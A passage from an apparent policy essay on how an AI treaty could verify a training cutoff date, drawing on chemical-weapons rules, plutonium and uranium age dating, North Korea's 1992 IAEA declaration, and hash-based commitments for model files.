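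A fixed date also gives every state the same cutoff. The NPT entered into force for late joiners only when they deposited their ratification, but its 1967 cutoff applies to them too. If an AI treaty's cutoff were instead the day it entered into force for each state, operators could move their runs to countries that had not yet joined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate rules for "old" weapons. The definition published by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, covers weapons made before 1925 and weapons made between 1925 and 1946 that are now too deteriorated to use. For the second group, the weapon's condition supports the claimed date, because a state that wanted to pass off a new shell as one from 1940 would first have to ruin it.

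The convention also lets states not declare chemical weapons that they buried on their own territory before 1977, as long as the weapons stay buried. An AI treaty could similarly exempt old saved weights until someone trains them further. States must declare their other chemical weapons within 30 days of the convention taking effect for them, a quarter of the time that Scher and colleagues allow for chips.

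### The age of plutonium

The closest precedent is a treaty that diplomats have discussed for decades but not yet concluded. It would ban producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. UNIDIR's *Addressing disparities in a non-discriminatory fissile material treaty* (2023) says that verification should guarantee that no material produced after the treaty enters into force goes into weapons. If states could keep their old stocks uninspected, they would have a reason to pass off new material as old.

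Plutonium contains a clock that can help with this. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. When a chemical plant separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, it also removes the americium, which sets the clock to zero. If $R$ is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is approximately

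$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + R)}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{14.3 \text{ years}} \approx 0.0485 \text{ per year}$$

The formula ignores the much slower decay of the americium. If a laboratory finds 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, the plant separated the plutonium about a year ago. *Development Of Pu/Am-241 Age Dating Capabilities For Analysis Of Nuclear Materials* (Sturm, Koepf and Bosko, 2021) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tested two ways of measuring this ratio on samples with known production dates. The agency wants to use the results to check states' declarations.

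The method dates the plutonium's separation, not its production in a reactor, so here too the treaty would have to specify which event counts. A state could make new plutonium look older by leaving some americium in it. Other pairs of isotopes, such as plutonium-239 and the uranium-235 it decays into, provide a check because they should all give the same age.

Uranium is harder to date than plutonium. *Verification of a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* calls the age of uranium particles in an enrichment plant "the most direct confirmation" of compliance, but uranium decays very slowly. About one atom of plutonium-241 in 21 decays in a year, compared with one in 350,000 for uranium-234, the isotope commonly used to date uranium. An expert report attached to the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 11 September 2012* (2012) adds that a state may not want to reveal the composition of its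 old material, but notes that most highly enriched uranium is decades old, which makes it easier to tell from new production.

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA, in its first report on its nuclear material, that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. The agency's isotopic analysis of samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, in different years. The plutonium also didn't match the waste, which the IAEA said suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. The agency couldn't tell from the samples whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

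### Why files have no isotopes

A digital file's bits do not change with age, and a copy is identical to the original. The owner can change the creation date that a computer displays. Wear on a hard drive does not show how old a file is, because an operator can write a new file to an old drive.

A model's answers about events after the cutoff can show that it is newer than its claimed date, but an operator can prevent this by training only on older data. The closest equivalent to radioactive decay is a calculation that a computer can only do one step at a time. If an operator started one from a file's hash on 15 December and kept it running, the number of steps would show roughly how old the file was. But the operator has to start it at the time, and a forger with a faster chip can catch up. A forger who started on 20 January with a chip only 10 percent faster would make up the 36 days in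 about a year.

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with a plant's operating records, and their solution resembles a receipt rule. The 2012 expert report describes "mailbox" data, which the plant's operator enters into a system where nobody can change it afterwards. IAEA inspectors then check a random selection of the data.

In one respect, an AI treaty would be easier to verify than a ban on fissile material. States keep the details of their old plutonium secret, so inspectors may be unable to tell if someone adds to the stock. But an AI operator can commit to a list of hashes of all its old models without initially revealing anything about them, and any later addition to the list would be obvious.
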